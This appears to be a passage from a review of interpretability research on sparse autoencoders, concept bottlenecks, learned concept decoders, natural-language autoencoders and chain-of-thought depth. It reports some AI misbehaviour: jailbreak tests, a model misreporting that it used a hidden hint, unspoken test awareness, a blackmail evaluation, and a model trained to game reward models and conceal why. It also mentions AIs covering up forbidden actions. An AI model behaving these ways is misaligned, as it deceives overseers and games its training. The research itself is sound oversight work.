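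By the same reasoning, splitting never stops at a natural level of detail. If an input activates two perpendicular entries with a score of 1 each, the penalty is 2. A single new entry pointing along their sum would reduce it to √2. With unlimited entries, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has one for each distinct direction in which the data lie from a central point. This is close to the lookup tables that agents use when they have plenty of memory, and about as far from abstraction as a dictionary can get. Bussmann and colleagues mention a study in which doubling the size of an SAE produced a dictionary where only a third of the entries represented something new. Dorrell's results apply to an idealised dictionary with a penalty on activity, which practical encoders only approximate.

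A high enough price per entry can have the opposite effect and favour the general category. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption, but they mean that a parent entry such as "fruit" replaces its children, such as "apple" and "pear". Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, each represented by the shared fruit direction plus a part of its own with length α. Naming each kind costs λk, where λ is now a fixed price for each active entry. Using only "fruit" costs λ for the entry plus α²k in reconstruction error. The general entry is cheaper when

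λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two kinds of fruit and 0.375 for three. With one kind, using "fruit" alone is never the better choice, because it saves no entries and adds an error. So in this model, a tighter limit produces abstraction only when several members of a category are active together.

The formula closely predicted the changeover in simulations that compared the two costs directly, and SAEs trained on simulated data approximately matched it in 12 of 16 settings. Evidence from a real model is less direct. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the researchers preregistered a prediction that the estimated threshold would have a strong negative correlation with how often members of a family shared an entry. They found a positive correlation (0.41), which they traced to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, based on the directions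 in the dictionary, and fixed it before testing it on new word families. Its correlations in two layers were −0.61 and −0.91, both with the predicted sign.

### Too few entries, or too few active

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that shrinking the dictionary causes a different problem. They trained an SAE with a single entry on two features that had the same frequencies as "animal" and "dog" in the example above. Ideally, the entry would represent only "animal", but its direction contained about a quarter as much of "dog" as of "animal". This mixture rebuilds dogs better and other animals only slightly worse, so the average error is lower.

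They call this hedging, and it can happen even when the features do not form a hierarchy. If one feature tends to occur without the other, the entry can include a negative amount of the missing one. When the features were independent, the entry did not mix them.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the "animal" entry | Inactive on dogs | Its direction includes part of "dog" |
| Cause | The pressure for sparsity | The pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
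| Features affected | Those where one implies the other | Any that are correlated |
| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |

To detect hedging in SAEs for real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old entries had contained parts of the newly represented features, they should lose those parts. They did, far more in dictionaries with 4,096 entries or fewer than in larger ones, though the effect was still present at 65,536 entries. In one case, adding an entry for style sheets in web pages removed part of an older entry for the HTML attribute that links to them.

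When a dictionary is too small, its entries therefore mix general concepts with details of whatever tends to accompany them.

The same kind of mixing occurs when the dictionary is large enough but too few entries can be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used simulated data with five features, of which two were active on average. An SAE with an average of two active entries learned all five features correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active entries on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and four of its entries took on part of the fifth feature, which was correlated with the other four.

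With 50 features and an average of 11 active, an SAE restricted to five active entries had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same restriction. This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot reconstruction error against the number of active entries and prefer the design with the lowest curve. When the limit is too tight, a dictionary whose entries mix features scores better than the correct one.

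Allowing too many active entries also mixed features, but many entries stayed correct, whereas too low a limit affected every entry. Training that began with too low a limit did not fully recover when the researchers later raised it. Negative correlations are especially awkward for a reader. For example, an entry for French poetry might include a negative amount of Harry Potter only because the two rarely appear together.

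Nobody knows the true number of active features in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since mixing features makes them overlap more. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when the limit fell below about 200 active entries. Simple classifiers that could read only a few entries also did best at a limit of about 200, averaged over more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 entries active at once.

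The best limit was lower than 200 in the first-letter experiments, where the cleanest entries came from SAEs with 25 to 50 active entries in the model's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones. A single limit may be too tight for some entries and too loose for others. Still, an intermediate limit worked best in both studies, so the sparsest description was not the most legible.

An SAE can learn the wrong features even when the limit on active features is correct. Korznikov and colleagues simulated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, whereas the earlier test had only 50 features in the same number of dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 entries and the correct average of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, TopK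 recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. All four still explained 71% of the variance in the activations. They recovered mainly the most common features and missed rare ones, which may matter most to someone looking for unusual behaviour.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general and specific entries together by changing what the SAE has to reconstruct. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 entries, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors,

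Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the version rebuilt from the first m entries alone.

Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" is only in a larger one. Making "animal" inactive on dogs would still mean one fewer active entry in the full dictionary. But it would raise the smallest dictionary's error on dogs, because that dictionary has no "dog" entry to use instead. Training on the nested errors therefore favors keeping the general entry active.

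The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with a standard one on Gemma-2-2B. Both used BatchTopK with an average of 40 active entries.

| | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE removed most of the absorption, but its reconstruction was slightly worse and training took about 50% longer. It also did better than the standard SAE when a classifier had to recognise a profession, sentiment, language or news topic from a single entry. Switching off the entries for one concept disrupted other concepts less. Most of these results held or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs' results often got worse.

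For a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 300 entries had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. With 1,000 entries, "Lily" had its own entry and the general one no longer activated on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 entries also had an entry for "Lily", but its general entry for female words still activated on the name.

These results suggest that a limit on activity alone does not produce general entries, but adding a limit on size can. The gain in legibility is less clear. A language model could predict the activity of entries from their descriptions about as well for the Matryoshka SAE as for the standard SAE. Such scores capture little, though, because they barely fall when a general entry misses a few cases. Bussmann and colleagues did not test the entries on people.

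The smallest dictionaries are also narrow enough for hedging to occur. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries' errors less weight so that absorption and hedging would partly cancel out, since absorption subtracts "dog" from what the "animal" encoder measures and hedging adds it. In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner dictionary a weight of 0.25 left almost no error. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved results on several tests, including recognising concepts from a few entries. Neither problem went away, and the best weight probably differs between features.

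### Random networks, repeated runs and simple probes

A readable entry may reflect a network's input text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the entry.

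The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, and differed more in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred. In an ordinary random network, "dog" has the same code each time, and later layers preserve much of that pattern. An SAE can then find an entry for "dog", and a person can label it correctly, but the label describes the input more than any computation the network learned.

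Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased from layer to layer, as it would if later layers represented more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, because most entries responded to only one or a few tokens. So trained and random networks could get the same score on the usual measure of legibility, even though only the trained ones became more abstract with depth. Spread is only a rough sign of abstraction, since the activity of an entry for an arbitrary mixture of words would also be widely spread.

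Korznikov and colleagues ran a related control on trained networks by making parts of the SAE itself random. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The table compares their reported scores for these baselines with those for ordinary SAEs.

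| Test | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one property without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that high scores on these tests cannot establish that an SAE has found the network's own features, though ordinary SAEs may still learn something. The third version is less random than it sounds and has plenty of room to learn. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02.

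Korznikov and colleagues added the third version because they noticed that an ordinary SAE's error stops falling quickly while its directions are still close to where they started. If so, two SAEs with different random starting points could reach similar errors with different dictionaries. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Leask and others in which independently trained SAEs did break down the same activations inconsistently, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found SAEs sensitive to their starting point and settings. An entry that appears in only one run may still help to predict a model's behaviour, but a researcher can't assume that the model uses that concept as a unit. A simple check is to repeat the training and look for entries that recur, but this would not rule out absorption, because the same objective pushes every run towards it.

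Comparing SAEs with probes is a more practical test. In the first-letter experiments, no SAE entry matched a probe trained on the original activations. The "starts with S" entry scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Chanin and colleagues describe similar results for other concepts in their hedging study. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple linear probes detected concepts better than SAEs, even on unfamiliar kinds of data and with very few training examples. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at both detecting concepts and steering a model's output.

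The comparison leaves out one advantage of SAEs, which is that they can suggest properties nobody has thought to look for. A probe can't, because it needs labelled examples of the property. But a monitor that relied on a single SAE entry for deception could miss every kind of deception that had its own entry. Someone who found the entry could instead use it to collect examples, correct the labels by hand and train a probe on the original activations.

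## Sending activations through named concepts or English sentences

The entries of a sparse autoencoder get their labels after training, and nothing in the training makes those labels accurate. Researchers have also built channels from concepts and text that people can already read. A concept bottleneck model passes information through concepts that people chose in advance, and a Natural Language Autoencoder passes it through written English. A Predictive Concept Decoder learns its own concepts, but a language model must be able to use them to answer questions.

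### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. A model for identifying birds, for example, might score a photograph for concepts such as "red wings" and "hooked beak", then name the species from those scores alone. The training photographs need labels for the concepts as well as the species. A person can read the scores to see what the model based its answer on. If a score is wrong, the person can overwrite it and have the model recompute the answer. Researchers call this an intervention.

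A score can carry information that its label doesn't mention, a problem called leakage. This can happen because a score can take many values, while its label usually has only two. Suppose the score for "red wings" is 4.1 for one species and 4.2 for another. These scores convert to probabilities of 98.4% and 98.5%, so both mean that the wings are almost certainly red. But the second stage of the model can use the small difference to tell the species apart.

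Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the standard design does not limit how much information the scores carry. Training rewards each score for predicting its concept, and all the scores together for predicting the answer, but it does not penalise a score for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire picture and still predict its concept perfectly.

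One test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The model had to name the object's shape, but its only concepts were the object's colour and size. These reveal almost nothing about the shape, so a model using only that information should have done little better than guessing among four options. The standard concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly 100% of the time. A variant that passes yes-or-no concept predictions to its second stage, instead of scores, was correct 29.7% of the time. The standard model's scores also removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the picture's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

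### Adding a penalty on information

To close the leak, Almudévar and colleagues give each yes-or-no concept a fixed target score, +3 for yes and −3 for no, and penalise any departure from it. Training maximises

log q(y|z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ|zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ D[p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ)],

where x is the picture, y is the answer, cⱼ is the true label for concept j and zⱼ is its score. The first two terms reward correct answers and correct concepts, and a standard model has only these. The third penalises I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that a score provides about the picture beyond what the concept's true label provides. For a yes-or-no concept, it works out as half the squared distance between the score and its target. The encoder also adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would drown the difference between 4.1 and 4.2.

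The targets also make interventions simpler. To set a concept to "yes" in the repaired model, researchers set its score to +3. In a standard model no particular score means "yes", so they usually substitute a high value from the range seen in the data.

To measure leakage, the researchers left some properties of the pictures off the concept list. They then calculated how much more of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed than the true concept labels would. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and CUB contains photographs of birds.

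| Model | Shapes3D: leakage | Shapes3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: leakage | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 45.5% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With a weak penalty | 2.5% | 100.0% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With a strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

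On Shapes3D, the strong penalty removed the leakage and most of the accuracy, so the standard model's success had depended on leakage. The row for the weak penalty shows that a leakage test that checks only a few properties can miss the most important one. Leakage of the withheld properties, the colours of the floor and wall, had almost disappeared, but the model still named every shape from scores that were supposed to represent only colour and size.

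The penalty was much less effective on photographs. Even the strong version barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is difficult to remove completely when the data vary a lot. The penalty only slightly reduced accuracy in recognising the concepts themselves, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB. It also made interventions more reliable. Correcting many concepts at once sometimes increased a standard model's errors, presumably because overwriting a concept's score erased the other information it carried.

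Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, got a more encouraging result on accuracy. They added a penalty to several existing designs, so that training aims to maximise

I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C),

where C is the concept layer and Z is the network's representation just before it. The table gives results on CUB for one of their two versions of the penalty. Leakage here is an impurity score that roughly measures how much more the concept scores reveal about each other's concepts than the true labels would.

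| Design | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Leakage without | Leakage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, both stages trained together | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.69 | 2.00 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, stages trained separately | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| IntCEM, trained to expect interventions | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.74 | 6.07 |
| AR-CBM, which predicts concepts in sequence | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.90 | 2.72 |

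A model with no concept layer reached 91.9% accuracy, so all these designs still lose a lot of accuracy by using concepts. On a set of animal photographs, the penalty made little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

The two penalties differ in how they treat leaked information that helps with the task, which may explain why accuracy fell in one study and rose in the other. Almudévar and colleagues penalize all information in a concept's score that the concept's label does not explain, even if it would help with the answer. Galliamov and colleagues reward I(C;Y), so information that helps predict the species can remain in the concept layer even if it is unrelated to the concept's name. Their impurity score covers only information about other concepts on the list, so it would not detect other leaks.

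It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from compression. When Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in each layer, they found that some standard models compressed the picture *more* than the penalised ones did, yet leaked more. They suggest that the standard models had discarded useful information along with the rest. They tried six values of β, got inconclusive results and settled on 0.5. Fewer bits therefore do not guarantee a cleaner concept. In language models, too, the kind of information seemed to matter at least as much as the amount.

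These repairs make a channel's contents match its labels more closely, but the abstraction comes from the list of concepts, and someone still has to choose the right ones. That may be the hardest part for an overseer who doesn't yet know what a model is doing wrong.

### Concepts that another model must be able to use

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, let training choose the concepts. Their system describes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which stays unchanged:

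1. For each token, an encoder computes a score for each of 32,768 concepts from the model's activations at layer 15, and keeps the 16 highest.
2. The encoder turns those 16 scores into a new list of numbers, which goes to a decoder. The decoder is a copy of the same language model with a small set of trainable adjustments.
3. The decoder receives a question in English and has to answer it from the concepts alone.

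The encoder has no access to the question, so it cannot send just the answer. Its concepts have to be useful for many possible questions.

Pretraining needs no labels. The researchers cut passages of web text into three segments of 16 tokens. The original model processes the first two, the encoder passes on concepts for the middle segment, and the decoder predicts the last one. Training minimises

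−Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a)),

where sₜ is a token of the last segment and E(a) is the encoded activations. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as the user's job or marital status.

There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 concepts from 32,768, so the choice can carry about 196 bits per token. Recording each concept's strength with 16 bits adds 256 bits, for a total of 452. The original 4,096 activations could hold 65,536 bits at the same precision, about 145 times as many. But identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17 bits, so 452 bits can hold the token and a good deal of its context.

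Huang and colleagues tested how legible 400 randomly chosen concepts were with the usual automated method, predicting each concept's activity from its description. With less than 36 million tokens of training data, the concepts scored higher than the entries of SAEs trained on the same text, whether the SAEs had 16 or 50 entries active at once. With more data, the SAEs with 50 active entries scored higher than the concepts, because the decoder's concepts stopped improving at around 100 million tokens.

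The training objective probably caused this plateau. SAEs also levelled off when the researchers trained them to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction may be too easy a goal. Training a system only to predict the next few words does little to make it develop clear concepts for anything those words don't depend on.

### When 16 concepts are enough

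To test how much the narrow channel reduced accuracy, the researchers compared their decoder with LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder has the same design but receives the full activations. They asked both decoders about the user's gender and age, which they had left out of the training questions. The version with 16 concepts did much worse with little pretraining, but from 36 million tokens onwards the two were about equally accurate. A version that used a ready-made SAE as its encoder did poorly, so the concepts had to be learned together with the decoder.

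That last result also has a downside, because concepts that are useful to a decoder may not be clear to a person. In one example, the model had assumed that its user was a man, and the relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". A language model can learn that this concept indicates a male user, but a person who read the description might think that someone called Luis had come up in the conversation.

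Other tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, and showed when the bottleneck hurt. The researchers fed the decoder activations from three kinds of jailbreak and asked what the model was thinking about. In one kind, the dangerous instructions appear in a story about a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful request half the time from 16 concepts, while every other method stayed below 30%. Another kind spreads the request over an invented conversation in which three people each speak one word at a time. There, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success, even though it had not been trained on unrestricted activations.

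The bottleneck also made a hidden hint harder to detect. The model had to name prime numbers it did not know, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation typically cited clever mathematics instead of the hint. Decoders with full access to the activations were the best at revealing the hint. A decoder limited to 16 concepts did reasonably well only after 72 million tokens of pretraining. In both tasks, the activations contained the information, but the 16 strongest concepts did not convey it well enough.

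Training with the bottleneck may still have helped the decoder. When Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck at test time, the decoder outperformed LatentQA despite having the same architecture and inputs. They think that training the decoder to work from concepts may have taught it to use finer details of the activations.

### Using the concepts to check an answer

The practical argument for such a channel is that a person can check the decoder's claims against the concepts it received. *Scalable end to end interpretability*, an essay by the team behind the decoder, presents communication bottlenecks as a way to let people extract what a trained assistant has learned. In one test, the original model refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the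 time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts.

That description also covered full stops, formal contexts, responsibility and references to future events, so it could fit many passages. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the concept were rare in harmless requests. The evidence is better in a second case, where Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder's explanations of this error sometimes cited times and dates, and concepts for dates were among the most active more than 90% of the time. Earlier work had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is independent evidence that the concepts identified a cause.

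An ordinary SAE may still be the better choice for someone who wants to read the dictionary entries directly. When Huang and colleagues injected known concepts, such as denim or oceans, into the activations, both dictionaries usually had a related entry among the 16 closest, but more of the SAE's entries were directly relevant. Huang and colleagues point out that their concepts are legible to the decoder, which is only a very rough proxy for a human reader.

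### Describing an activation in English

Written English removes the need for a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives a single activation vector, h, and writes an explanation, z. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and has to rebuild the vector. Both begin as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Training minimises the average error,

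L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²],

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. The researchers report the variance explained, 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²], where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training. The verbaliser has to choose words, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several explanations of the same activation and gets a larger reward for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

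An explanation can be almost 500 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000, they could carry about 7,800 bits, 17 times as many as the 16 concepts and their strengths can.

L doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any sense a person would recognise. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "mouse" and "rabbit", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction error would be the same, but every reader would be misled. The information bottleneck has the same recoding problem, and two fluent language models can recode in far more ways than a small encoder can.

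The text stays in ordinary English because the verbaliser is first trained on English summaries. Before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads truncated texts and writes short summaries of what a model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This warm start alone brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a Kullback–Leibler penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from this style.

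In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained increased, so the loss alone does not keep the text readable. The researchers expect that readable runs would also degenerate under enough optimisation pressure, although they have not seen this happen.

With the warm start and the penalty, the main training raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took much longer. The explanations also became more informative about things the researchers could check, such as a user's occupation, but some gains were small. For example, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. This suggests that the initial summaries had already taught the verbaliser much of what that test measures.

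### Whether the words carry hidden information

Rewriting the text should destroy any private code the two models had developed in its wording or layout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. This is good evidence against codes based on word choice or order.

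Two other rewrites did much more damage. One cut the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers do not count this as a sign of a hidden code, because both rewrites remove content. But a person would normally ignore one of two contradictory claims, while the reconstructor apparently works better with both. The effect may also have grown late in training.

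False details can also help the reconstructor. One explanation falsely described a passage about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most false claims were related to the true subject, and deleting a related false claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. The wrong chronicle's name can still indicate to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history, but it misleads a person who takes it literally. Paraphrasing cannot expose this kind of leakage, because a careful paraphrase repeats the false claim. It could not expose the swap of "rabbit" and "mouse" either.

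Editing the explanation is a better test of that. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

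The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more likely. In both cases, the words had roughly their ordinary meanings. But the second result is fragile, because the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

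The text got steadily worse and harder to read during training, as one might expect when no reward depends on writing quality. Some of this decline may be avoidable. In informal experiments, changing the reward formula produced clearly better writing at the same level of variance explained, although training was slower.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting an explanation's general themes more than its details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. In their tests, thematic claims and recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the tests covered only claims about the input text, which can be checked against that text, and there is no such check for claims about what the model is planning or assuming. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could add plausible inferences that the activation does not contain.

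This preference for themes is the closest the study comes to showing abstraction. The verbaliser has to summarise long passages because its text is too short to copy them, although it sometimes quotes sentences word for word. The bottleneck makes the description more general but doesn't affect the representation, because the model under study stays unchanged.

### What the explanations found in audits

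The results are most convincing when an explanation led researchers to something they could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model began to answer, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

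Explanations also contained signs that the model recognised it was being tested, which it had not mentioned in its replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding, and less than 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

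Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. The measured rate of test awareness fell or stayed the same in each. They also altered the activations along a direction associated with evaluation, and the rate moved as expected. These checks support comparisons between situations but not the exact percentages. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the explanations gave a lower rate than the model's own written remarks did. Even explanations for tokens right next to such a remark did not mention it, so the absence of test awareness from an explanation is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

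The auditing game tested whether the explanations were useful in practice. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and it concealed the reason for them. An AI auditor won if it discovered the common motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors won between 12% and 15% of the time when they could use the explanations and less than 3% of the time when they could not, even with other interpretability tools.

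The SAE had entries for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. The English explanations sometimes named that idea. They did not help auditors find many more of the individual habits. They mainly helped by connecting the habits to a single cause, which free text can express even when a fixed dictionary has no entry for it.

There are two reasons for caution besides the low success rate. First, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on documents about the supposed flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their method brought out this knowledge, so some of the text could come from the verbaliser's weights instead of the activation it was describing. That may not matter to an auditor who only wants a lead, but it makes the explanation less reliable as a reading of a particular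 activation. Second, the choice of layer mattered, because explanations from a later layer often mentioned specific habits but not the underlying motive.

When auditors could search the model's pretraining text, which contained the planted documents, search worked well and the explanations brought no benefit. The explanations are most useful when nobody knows what to search for. They also take a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Reading a whole transcript this way becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

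### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but by December 2026 it was putting more effort into work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more.

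Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team also investigates cases where AI models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, because explaining such behaviour often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Anthropic wrote in May that its researchers try to confirm findings from Natural Language Autoencoders by independent methods before fully trusting them, and that the autoencoders were impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

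## Written reasoning as a bottleneck on computation

A Natural Language Autoencoder translates a model's activations into English, but the model doesn't use that text. A chain of thought is text that a language model writes while working towards an answer and then uses as it continues. People can read it without special tools, and AI companies monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. How far they can rely on it depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything down.

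### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A standard transformer generates one token per forward pass. In each pass, the activations for the latest token move up through the layers, and the model samples the next token from the final layer's output. Attention also lets each layer use information from earlier tokens, but only what lower layers computed for those tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but it can return to a lower layer only through the sampled token, which enters the first layer at the start of the next pass.

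Suppose a problem takes ten arithmetic operations, each using the previous result, and a model has enough layers to do three in a row in one pass. A longer prompt doesn't help, because it doesn't increase the number of operations the model can do in a row. But if the model writes down the result after the third, sixth and ninth operations, it can use each result as input to the next pass and finish the problem on the fourth.

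When a model generates a token, it can use the thousands of activations stored for earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. A chain of thought therefore doesn't tightly limit the total information that reaches the next step. It does limit the information that can return to the lower layers, to about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. Without writing, a model can do a lot of work in parallel but can't carry out a long series of dependent steps.

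### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a network as a circuit, a graph of simple operations called gates. Gates that combine values, such as addition, take two inputs. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions but a depth of only ten, because the circuit can add many pairs at once.

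For a network that computes a function f, the depth is

Depth(f) = min_C max_P Length(P),

where C is any circuit that computes f and P is any path through it. The number of gates must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this condition, a giant lookup table with an entry for every possible input could make almost any function look shallow.

For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output multiplies, then adds four products in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

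The next step is to mark some nodes of the graph as interpretable. For each interpretable node u, let fᵘ be the function that computes it from the interpretable nodes before it. Opaque serial depth is then

max_u Depth(fᵘ),

the longest stretch of computation between one readable point and the next. If every token counts as readable, a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass.

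Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. In these bounds, T is the number of tokens.

| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
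| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

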